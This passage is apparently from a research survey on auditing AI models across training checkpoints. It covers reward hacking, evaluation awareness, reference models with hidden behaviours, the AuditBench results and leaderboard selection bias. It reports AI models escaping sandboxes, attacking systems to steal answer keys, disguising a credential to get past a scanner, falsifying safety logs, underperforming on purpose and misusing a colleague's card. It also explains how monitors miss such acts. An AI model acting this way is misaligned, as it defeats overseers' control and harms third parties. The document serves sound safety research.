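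| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

Most of these cases were mild. In 42% of Mythos 5's flagged rollouts, the model reasoned that the tests would not check for the violation. Because the rates did not rise over training, Anthropic concluded that training was not obviously rewarding the behaviour, but it found no single root cause.

The percentages show what the classifier flagged, so some of the steady 2.5% may be false alarms. Correcting for the classifier's errors would make the falls proportionally larger. With the error rates from the earlier example, Mythos 5's fall from 3.4% to 2.0% would become 3.0% to 1.3%. The mix of training tasks also differed between models, so a difference between two rows may come from the tasks.

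A separate search found behaviour closer to the incident in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training rollouts, where the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying the environment was simulated. These cases were concentrated in tasks that involved operating websites and applications, some of which had flaws that made the intended solution impossible. In one, the model bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card because it was "a sandbox anyway". The websites were in fact simulated, but Anthropic suspects that so much training in simulations may bias models towards assuming they are in one.

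False alarms are a serious problem when the behaviour is this rare. Even a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean rollouts would flag about five of them for every real case it found.

The incident shows how badly a classifier can miss. Anthropic tested its monitor for sabotage and unusually reckless acts on the record of Mythos 5's attack. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. Using a second model to check the first does not necessarily solve this. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's graders come largely from the same family as the models they judge, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

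### One test on every checkpoint

Rollouts show how the model behaved on the tasks it was given at that point in training. To compare behaviour on the same tasks, a developer can run one test on several checkpoints. Anthropic wrote 12 simulated scenarios that tend to provoke biased reasoning, ran each one five times per checkpoint, and had a model score the severity of the bias from 1 to 10. Opus 5's average score fell from about 4.4 early in training to 1.9 in the middle and 1.7 at the end.

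The classifier flagged nearly the same share of Opus 5's training rollouts throughout the same period. Both results can be right, because the scenarios provoke severe cases and the classifier mostly flagged mild ones. But a developer with only the rollouts would have missed the improvement.

Checkpoints also let researchers continue training from the same point in two different ways. Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, when its average score was about 5.2, and trained one copy with more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. In some of these tasks, a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible, and the model is rewarded only if it accepts failure. This copy finished at 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 finished at 4.1. Each version was trained only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

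Anthropic had faced a similar choice before releasing Mythos 5, when it trained one version with early forms of these tasks and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had previously seen between runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks that removing the tasks was a mistake, and that it probably helped make Mythos 5 less well aligned than later models.

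### When cheating in training changes other behaviour

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with the program that checks the answer. Researchers at Anthropic studied its wider effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. Models that learned to use the cheats then behaved badly in unrelated tests. Training on the documents alone had not increased this misbehaviour, so the change came during reinforcement learning.

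In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of gpt-oss, because outsiders have neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's training tasks. In one version, they trained each model on about 70,000 documents describing three cheats, then ran reinforcement learning with two seeds per model and prompts that didn't mention cheating.

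Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither gpt-oss model did. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model misbehaved in 12.8% and 10.0% of cases in its two runs, and the 32-billion-parameter model in 6.3% and 5.7%. These figures are averages over six tests, but they mostly reflect one test, which checks whether the model will frame a colleague. The smaller model did so 65% of the time with one seed and 39% with the other. The 65% alone accounts for almost 11 of the 12.8 points.

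Golechha and colleagues also ran the same reinforcement learning with the cheats disabled. Even then, the smaller model misbehaved slightly more after training, so the increase from cheating was clear only for the larger one. They also tested the models before reinforcement learning and found that, unlike in Anthropic's study, the documents alone had increased misbehaviour in the larger Olmo model and in gpt-oss-120b. Someone comparing only the original and final models would have wrongly attributed all of the change to cheating.

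The experiment supports Anthropic's main finding but suggests it is less general than it appeared. It also shows that classifiers relying on written reasoning can miss cheating. In some runs, the model worked on a genuine solution in its reasoning and then cheated. This was more common with a high KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting point.

In a later, larger experiment at Anthropic, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and attacked other organisations' systems to steal an answer key. The checkpoint it started from never made unauthorised attacks. The trained model seemed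 well behaved in tests without an obvious grader, so it would have been hard to identify from ordinary alignment tests.

Qi and colleagues call reward hacking a plausible risk factor for the real incidents. The comparison with the starting checkpoint cannot support a stronger claim, because the later model had also undergone much more reinforcement learning. A control with the cheats disabled, like the one in the UK experiment, would help separate the effect of reward hacking from that of the additional training.

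### Awareness of being tested

In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that a model's evaluation awareness increased during an experimental reinforcement-learning run, which was part of training OpenAI's o3 to be more capable and came before any safety training. The share of alignment-test rollouts in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run contained no alignment tasks.

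Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined the run in more detail in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* and found that the share stayed at zero on capability tests. When asked directly, the model did not get significantly better at distinguishing tests from real use. This suggests that training changed how readily the model raised the subject, not its ability to recognise a test.

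This kind of awareness weakens a test of the finished model because the test may no longer represent ordinary use. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of cases when it does not suspect a test and in 2% when it does. If it suspects a test 2% of the time, the measured rate is

0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 2% = 9.8%.

A model that breaks a rule 10% of the time when it suspects no test, and less often when it does, would score better if it suspected tests more often, even if its behaviour when it suspects nothing stayed the same. If it suspected a test 20.6% of the time, its measured rate of rule-breaking would be 8.4%, and at 80% it would be 3.6%. The effect is less regular in practice. Reasoning about tests did affect how often o3 misbehaved, but during the experimental run its misbehaviour often stayed high while that reasoning increased.

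Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured a broader habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight outside the story of the task. In one test, which puts the model under pressure to falsify safety logs, a late checkpoint from before safety training falsified the logs in 95.2% of rollouts and showed metagaming in 54.9%. The released o3 falsified them in 0.7% and showed metagaming in 2.7%. Someone who tested only the released model would not know there was a drop to explain. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write its reasoning down. OpenAI is still working on how to distinguish the two.

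In a test of deliberate underperformance, by contrast, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% between the late checkpoint and release, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

A series of checkpoints can also show which stage of training changed a behaviour. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Bharadwaj and Kirk tracked written evaluation awareness across the published stages of Olmo 3. This awareness was negligible during pretraining and rose substantially when the model learned from example answers. It then fell during training on preferred and rejected answers, and rose again during the final reinforcement learning stage.

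Counts of written awareness also have weaknesses. During the o3 run, words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly referred to graders outside the story, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to review many rollouts by hand to notice this. A classifier that relied on a fixed list of words would have become less sensitive as training went on. Measures can also disagree. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, reports that the model mentioned being tested more often than its predecessors did, but that results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, indicated the opposite. Anthropic was confident that the Petri result was wrong.

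Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, avoid relying on what the model writes about its grader. They fine-tune two copies of a checkpoint on synthetic documents with opposite claims. One set claims that the grader prefers programs written in style X while the developer prefers style Y, and the other set reverses the preferences. The difference between the copies is the "grader gap":

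grader gap = rate of X when the grader prefers X − rate of X when the grader prefers Y.

If the first copy uses style X in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap. Across checkpoints of an o3 reinforcement-learning run, the gap tended to grow, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and the developer, stayed near zero. In two honesty tests, the early checkpoint behaved similarly whichever claim it had learned, but the late checkpoint was much more honest when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

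### Comparing the internals of two checkpoints

Researchers can also look for changes in a model's activations. One method uses a crosscoder, a small extra network that describes the activations of two models with a single set of features. To compare checkpoints A and B, the researcher gives both the same text and records their activations, a_A and a_B, at one layer. The crosscoder converts each pair into a long list of feature strengths, s, almost all of them zero, and tries to reconstruct both sets of activations from that list:

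a_A ≈ D_A s + b_A

a_B ≈ D_B s + b_B.

D_A and D_B are tables of numbers with one column per feature, and b_A and b_B are constants. Training adjusts all of them to make the reconstructions as accurate as possible. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to represent something recognisable, such as text in French.

The researcher then compares the lengths of each feature's two columns. If a feature's column has a length of 0.1 in D_A and 1.9 in D_B, D_B has 95% of the combined length, which suggests that the feature appeared between the two checkpoints. The researcher reads the passages that activate the feature most strongly to get an idea of what it represents. To check whether it affects behaviour, the researcher adds its D_B column to B's activations while B generates text, a technique called steering, and sees whether the output changes.

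*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trained crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations to compare separately developed models, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two checkpoints of one model are easier to match because they share an architecture and a tokenizer, but the changes between them may be small. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning. It identified the purpose of the fine-tuning from the features and steering alone, including in models trained on synthetic documents and models that became broadly misaligned after narrow training. It scored about as well as a method in which an AI agent questions the model, although the comparison used that method's best published results rather than rerunning all its tests.

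A long reinforcement-learning run changes a model in many more ways than narrow fine-tuning does. A crosscoder would probably find many new features, and someone would have to decide which ones mattered.

A classifier that reads activations can instead check for one property throughout training. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in which such a classifier detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled reinforcement-learning rollouts. It is difficult to correct this kind of rate for the classifier's errors, because a person can read a rollout to check whether the model cheated, but the text may not show whether it was aware of a grader.

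### Failures that appeared only in use

All these methods depend on the developer putting the model in a situation that brings out the behaviour and knowing what to look for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company trained a model to work alone for very long periods and gave some employees access to it. The model behaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-release tests had neither brought out nor been designed to detect, and the company paused access.

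In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted its work publicly. Earlier models had given up in the same situation. A half-hour test would have recorded the new model as contained.

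In another case, a scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. OpenAI points out that each step could look acceptable on its own, so a classifier that judges single actions could miss the behaviour.

OpenAI built new tests from these failures and added a monitor that follows a whole task. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be low-severity. The model did not necessarily attempt the same thing each time, which weakens this evidence.

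Anthropic's incidents exposed a similar gap in its testing, which had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents.

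Real use also provides far more cases than tests do. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. At that rate, a test with 3,000 conversations would have a 26% chance of including even one example. The true rate could be higher, because they checked by hand only the conversations a classifier had flagged.

After real use reveals a problem, developers can go back to saved checkpoints to study it. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before it analysed the incidents, but afterwards it could run its new test on models going back to Claude 4 and on checkpoints from recent training runs to see how the behaviour had changed. Mowshowitz reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had agreed to let METR use checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning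 run to search for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed.

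## Checking the methods on models with known properties

A search through checkpoints and rollouts can find nothing because the model lacks the property or because the method can't detect it. To tell which, someone has to try the method on a model known to have the property.

Chemists routinely check their methods on samples with known contents. A laboratory that tests drinking water for lead also tests a reference material, whose lead content other laboratories have already established, and a blank that contains no lead. If the instrument fails to detect lead in the reference material, its negative results for drinking water are worthless, and if it detects lead in the blank, its positive results are doubtful. The reference material also has to resemble the real samples, because the same amount of lead can be easier to measure in purified water than in seawater.

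There are no ready-made language models with a known amount of dishonesty, so researchers have to make their own reference models, as they did to study withheld abilities and planted strings. Anyone can train a property into an open-weight model, but only the developer of a closed model has the internal access to do this to that model at any stage of its training.

### How to run the check

The researcher first plants the property, usually by fine-tuning on conversations that show the behaviour or on invented documents that describe it. The clean models need similar training without the behaviour, or a method may appear to work when it only detects fine-tuning. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made matched pairs of this kind in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. In one pair, the first model left out warnings about obvious dangers only when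 its instructions said nobody would review its answers, while the second always gave the warnings.

Next, the researcher confirms that the property is present. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases in medical models, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman. They measured how often each model chose the biased answer, then removed the intended trigger from the cases and measured again, because a model that gives everyone the same diagnosis has a different fault from the one they intended. Published reference models need this check too. Before using models from an existing collection, Kane and colleagues tested how clearly each one showed its stated behaviour against preregistered criteria, and went ahead with seven.

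The testers must not know in advance which property the model has. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), an AI auditor knew that a model might have a hidden preference but not what the preference was for. A session counted as a detection only if the final report named the preference, for example as one for owls. Knowing to look for a preference still makes the task easier than a real audit, in which the fault could be of any kind.

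To learn whether access matters, the researcher gives different testers different levels of access to the same models, with the same amount of time. The researcher then counts detections on the models with planted properties and false alarms on the clean ones.

### What an alarm means

Suppose a method raises an alarm on 18 of 20 planted models and on 2 of 20 clean ones. Its detection rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. Now a regulator uses it on 1,000 real models, of which one in 50 has the property:

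- 20 models have the property, and the method detects 18 of them.
- 980 models do not have it, and the method raises an alarm on 98 of them.

Of the 116 alarms, 18 are correct, so a model that sets off an alarm has a 16% chance of having the property. That is eight times the original 2%, which justifies a closer look but not the conclusion that the model has the property. A model that passes has about a 0.2% chance of having it.

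Even these figures are uncertain. Two alarms on 20 clean models are consistent with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%, so the chance that an alarm is correct could be anywhere from 60% down to 5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models with no alarms.

If a second method had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, alarms from both would raise the probability to about 62%. But two methods that rely on the same prompts, or on the same model as a judge, will tend to make the same mistakes. Kane and colleagues present their method, which relies on fine-tuning, partly as an addition to audits that use other kinds of evidence.

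### Four teams and a hidden objective

The best-known test of human auditors is a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to please the reward model that scores its answers during reinforcement learning. They then trained it not to reveal this when people tried to make it confess. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

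The auditing techniques included sparse autoencoders, which work like the crosscoders used to compare checkpoints but describe the activations of a single model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that doesn't require access to the activations, which is to ask the model to write the user's next message instead of its own. A model trained to keep a secret as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

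The game showed that people can find an objective a model was trained to conceal. It is weak evidence about how often they would succeed, because three successes in four attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. All four teams also examined the same model.

A comparison of four teams gives even weaker evidence about the effect of access. Suppose three teams have the weights and training data, the fourth has only prompts, and only the fourth fails. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, it would still be the fourth team one time in four. With three teams in each group and three bound to fail, the chance that all three failures would be the teams with only prompts is one in twenty. The UK sandbagging game is a better test of access because the same auditors worked at both levels, but it had only five models.

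People also cannot play the same game twice, because they know the answer the second time. Later researchers therefore replaced them with AI agents, which start each attempt with no memory of the last.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of 56 reference models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using example conversations or invented documents. They then trained each model not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. The stronger method rewarded discreet answers and also penalised confessions.

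The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most versions it also had one other tool. At the end of each attempt it listed ten possible hidden behaviours, and the attempt succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
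|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text without the chat format, with prompts from a second model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a second model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose opening the tester has written, with prompts from a second model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the second model | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
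| Summaries of conversations from Petri | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The best tools needed only inputs and outputs, but the tester had to control the format of the conversation, which a public chat page does not normally allow. The tools were effective because the second model generated many varied prompts. On its own, the agent seldom used the same techniques well. It never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the attempts that offered it.

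The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 points.

Some failures came from how the agent used the evidence. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. One model became more excitable as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this accurately, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. A more capable auditor might get more from the same tools, so the experiment does not show that activations contain less useful information than answers.

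The method used to plant a property in a model affected the agent's success as much as the choice of tools did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of attempts with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. A study using only one of these groups could have reached quite different conclusions about how well auditing works.

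AuditBench has two gaps that matter for judging the value of training access. Its main test includes no clean models, so it gives no false-alarm rate. An agent that must list ten suspicions would list ten for a clean model too. None of its tools provided the training data or a copy of the model from before the behaviour was planted.

### Whether planted properties are too easy to find

A copy from before the planting made a large difference in another experiment. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models with planted properties such as false beliefs about baking, a love of cats and a tendency to give risky financial advice. They gave the original and fine-tuned versions the same 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated

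average difference = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before).

Translating this average difference into the words it most resembled gave "stocks" and "investments", among others, for the model trained on risky financial advice. Steering the model with the difference while it answered unrelated questions made its answers drift towards the subject of its fine-tuning.

An AI auditor with these results and up to five prompts identified the broad subject for 91% of the models. The best auditor without these results identified it for 39%, with up to 50 prompts. For more specific descriptions, the figures were 30% and 1%.

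The web passages had nothing to do with finance or baking, so the fine-tuning had affected how the model processed all text. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, because when every training example concerns the same subject, the model can lower its loss by constantly representing that subject. The broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no such trace. A method could therefore score 91% on these reference models and find almost nothing in a commercial model that had learned an unwanted behavior among millions of varied examples, which weakens the argument for giving auditors earlier checkpoints on the basis of this result.

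Szablewski and colleagues tested the objection by planting the same property in different ways. They trained small models, with about 1 billion parameters, to have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They adjusted the training until the different versions of each quirk appeared about equally often in the models' answers, because a stronger quirk would be easier to find however it was planted.

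The most realistic version required the developer's original data and procedure, which are public for OLMo 2. Szablewski and colleagues changed some examples in one stage of its post-training and repeated the whole stage, so the model learned the quirk along with everything else. They used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases on average across the directly trained models, but in only 10.8% when the quirk had been part of normal post-training.

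An approach that needed fewer resources worked about as well. Szablewski and colleagues trained a second, unrelated model on the answers of a model with a quirk. The oracle's accuracy on these second models averaged 16.3%, and fell to 6.0% when the first model had learned the quirk from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers suggest that the second model lacks the unnatural style of the original training data because it learns only from another model's ordinary answers.

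So the objection is largely right about the common way of making reference models. But the quirks were trivial and the models were tiny. No one yet knows how the gap changes in a model hundreds of times larger.

### Whether failure on an easy test is informative

*Pando* (2026) partly defends the use of easy reference models. Its models make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden rule. *Pando* argues that a method that struggles in this simplified setting is unlikely to succeed in a real audit, which is harder. If so, easy reference models would be useful for rejecting methods, though not for approving them.

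Wang and colleagues found reasons to doubt the defence's assumption that unrealistic models are always easier to examine. Fine-tuning for a single behaviour can damage a model. The *Pando* models had learned to answer with one word, and some could no longer explain a decision. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models by a gentler method that kept the hidden rule. The logit lens, a tool that translates activations into words, tended to give better results on models that had regained more of their general ability.

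They found a similar pattern in 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues. The logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a method can fail on a reference model because the model is damaged, and might have worked on an undamaged one. *Pando*'s argument therefore holds only for reference models that still work normally.

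Damage from fine-tuning may also affect the planted property itself. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that narrowly fine-tuned models contradict themselves when asked the same thing repeatedly, while leading commercial models are much more consistent. A model that claims a harmful goal in one answer and denies it in the next is a poor stand-in for one that would consistently pursue that goal.

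### Making better references

Researchers disagree about how to make reference models more realistic. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. In their tests, adding even one unrelated document for every ten on the planted subject weakened the traces considerably, although some models then learned the planted facts less well. Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the quirk constant and made eight comparisons. Adding unrelated data made the quirk harder for the oracle to find in two of them, made it easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason for it, because it made their models' written reasoning less like the original's in all six comparisons.

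They suggest moving the finished model's weights part of the way back towards the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × weights after planting.

The planted model is unchanged at q = 1 and loses the planted property at q = 0. In one model with a bias about patients' ages, the bias was about as frequent at q = 0.8 as at q = 1. Lower values brought the model's medical accuracy even closer to the original model's, but at 0.6 and below the bias was too rare for the model to serve as a reference.

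Wang and colleagues then had an AI agent audit 163 medical models, starting from ten examples of each model's biased answers. The value of access depended on the bias, so a single success rate for "white-box auditing" would hide differences between biases. All three white-box tools improved the agent's descriptions of racial bias, but steering made its descriptions of age bias worse. With prompts alone, the agent did best on models whose written reasoning openly mentioned the bias.

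Another way to improve realism is to let the property develop during training. Anthropic trained its misaligned reward seeker this way, without writing examples of the attacks it later made.

Kane and colleagues went further and tested their method on behaviours that nobody had planted for research. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has no means of doing so. The method fine-tunes a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but updates only a small, random share of the trainable weights. A model that already has the tendency should need fewer adjustable weights to show it openly. The measure is

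R = (behaviour score after training a share p of the weights) / (score after training all of them).

With 5% of the weights, Qwen's R was 0.64 for claiming to have run code and zero for two comparison behaviours, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. An earlier large search for revealing prompts had not found either comparison behaviour in the model. Gemma needed far fewer weights to learn to express distress than to learn to answer in Greek.

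The method had also worked on five models with planted behaviours. Ten kinds of prompting attack had failed to separate these models from their clean partners, but training 5% of the weights separated all five pairs. The agreement between planted and natural cases is encouraging, though it is based on only two natural behaviours. The tester also has to suspect the right behaviour before choosing the examples, and Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

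Natural behaviours also have weaknesses as references. Failing to find prompts that make Qwen lash out does not prove that it never would, so researchers cannot be certain that any model lacks the behaviour. And they can use a natural behaviour as a reference only after someone has discovered it, which leaves out the ones that current methods miss. To test whether a method can detect behaviours like those, researchers still have to plant one and hide it well.

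## What happens to a measurement that guides training

A method that detects planted behaviour in reference models may fail on a model whose developer used that method during training. This is the strongest objection to measuring a model with access to its training. Someone who can measure a model during training can also train it to produce a particular result, and that result then no longer shows what it did before.

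Suppose that models trained in the usual way are usually honest with customers if they score well on an honesty test. A buyer can then treat a high score as evidence of honesty. But if a developer keeps adjusting the training until the score is high, the model may only have learned to answer that kind of question, and the buyer can't tell from the score whether this has happened. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control.

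A developer can let a measurement influence training by choosing checkpoints by their scores, adding training data that resembles the test, or directly rewarding or penalising the measured behaviour. Developers can do any of these without intending to mislead.

### Choosing the version with the best score

Near the end of development, a company often has several versions of a model that perform about equally well. Suppose it has 27 versions, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each on a different random set of 500 questions. The standard error of each score is about 2 points. Luck will inflate the top score, as it does when a tester tries many prompts and keeps the best result. The table shows the average inflation, assuming normally distributed errors.

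| Versions tested | Excess in standard errors | Excess on this test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.1 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.6 points |

The company would report about 74% for a model whose accuracy is 70%. The usual margin of error doesn't allow for this selection bias, because it assumes a single test of a single model.

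Companies normally give every version the same questions, which reduces the bias. An easy set of questions raises all the scores, so it doesn't affect which version wins. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the best of 27 would score about 2.9 points too high.

Choosing the top scorer is still sensible, since the versions may really differ. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point and they answer separate sets of questions, the best of 27 will score about 4.6 points above the average. About 0.9 points of that is a real improvement and 3.7 points is luck, so the score is much too high.

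Safety tests with a pass mark have the same problem. Suppose a developer will release a checkpoint only if it breaks a rule in at most 2% of 1,000 sampled rollouts. If the true rate is 2.5% at every checkpoint, each has about an 18% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one of ten checkpoints passes is about 86%.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength π and assumes that model i beats model j with probability

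π_i / (π_i + π_j).

On the leaderboard's scale, a model with a lead of 100 points should win about 64% of votes against the other model, ignoring ties.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions on the site and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that process images. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories in that period.

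To see how much luck could affect scores, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the site's operators. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The leaderboard's operator, Arena, replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. This is true, but selection bias comes from that noise. The intervals extended about 21 points either side of each score, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. Publishing only the better of two identical copies would raise the published score by about 6 points on average, and publishing only the best of 27 would raise it by about 22.

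Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their paper gives conflicting results, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary and about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. Arena objected that the size of the simulated gain depended on an arbitrarily chosen spread between versions. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions would require the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points. Noise in the votes would produce far less than that, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between the versions.

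Arena estimates a bias of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is plausible, since a simple calculation for 50 equally good models with that many votes each gives about 14 points. Arena also notes that the bias fades as people cast new votes. If the site combines old and new votes, a bias of 11 points after 3,000 votes falls to about 7 points after another 2,000, and to about 1 point after another 27,000. Counting only the new votes would remove the bias immediately. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release.

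The two sides also disagree about fairness. Arena says any developer may test as many versions as its system can handle, and that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. Singh and colleagues say only some companies knew they could test several versions. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Arena runs the leaderboard and many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on it. Arena says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

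Arena sees helping developers find their best model as a benefit. Customers benefit only if the developer sells them the version that earned the score, and Singh and colleagues found no guarantee of this.

### Adding training data that resembles the test

Testing on Chatbot Arena also gives a company training material, because the company receives the prompts that visitors send to its models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data. Old prompts are useful because some recur; 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

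Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data, then compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. A language model judged which answers were better. The last column gives the fine-tuned model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU |
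|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

They take this as a sign that the model improved at the test without improving in general. The MMLU comparison is weak evidence for that, because we wouldn't expect practice at conversation to teach a model many new facts. A better comparison would use conversations from another source. If the model also improved on those, the training would have taught it something customers want.

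Arena objected that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the result does not show that a model would rise on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had relied on a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and the leaderboard's rankings. But under Goodhart's law, a correlation across existing models may not hold for a model trained on this kind of prompt.

A developer can also use the prompts without training on them, by adding data on their common subjects or generating similar examples. A search for accidental contamination may then find no test questions in the training data, even though the test influenced the training.

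A measurement can stay useful even when developers optimise for it. OpenAI points out that many research teams have worked hard to lower log-perplexity, and that lowering it still produces gains in general intelligence. One reason may be that developers measure log-perplexity on text kept out of training. The model also can't improve its score by pleasing a grader, because it has to predict text that already exists.

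### Rewarding or penalising the behaviour itself

Reinforcement learning can optimize a model for a measurement far more strongly than choosing among finished versions does. Choosing among 27 versions uses at most log₂ 27, or about 4.8 bits, of information from the test, while a million rollouts, each graded pass or fail, can feed up to a million bits into training. With that much feedback, a model can learn to raise its score in ways the developer never intended, as in reward hacking.

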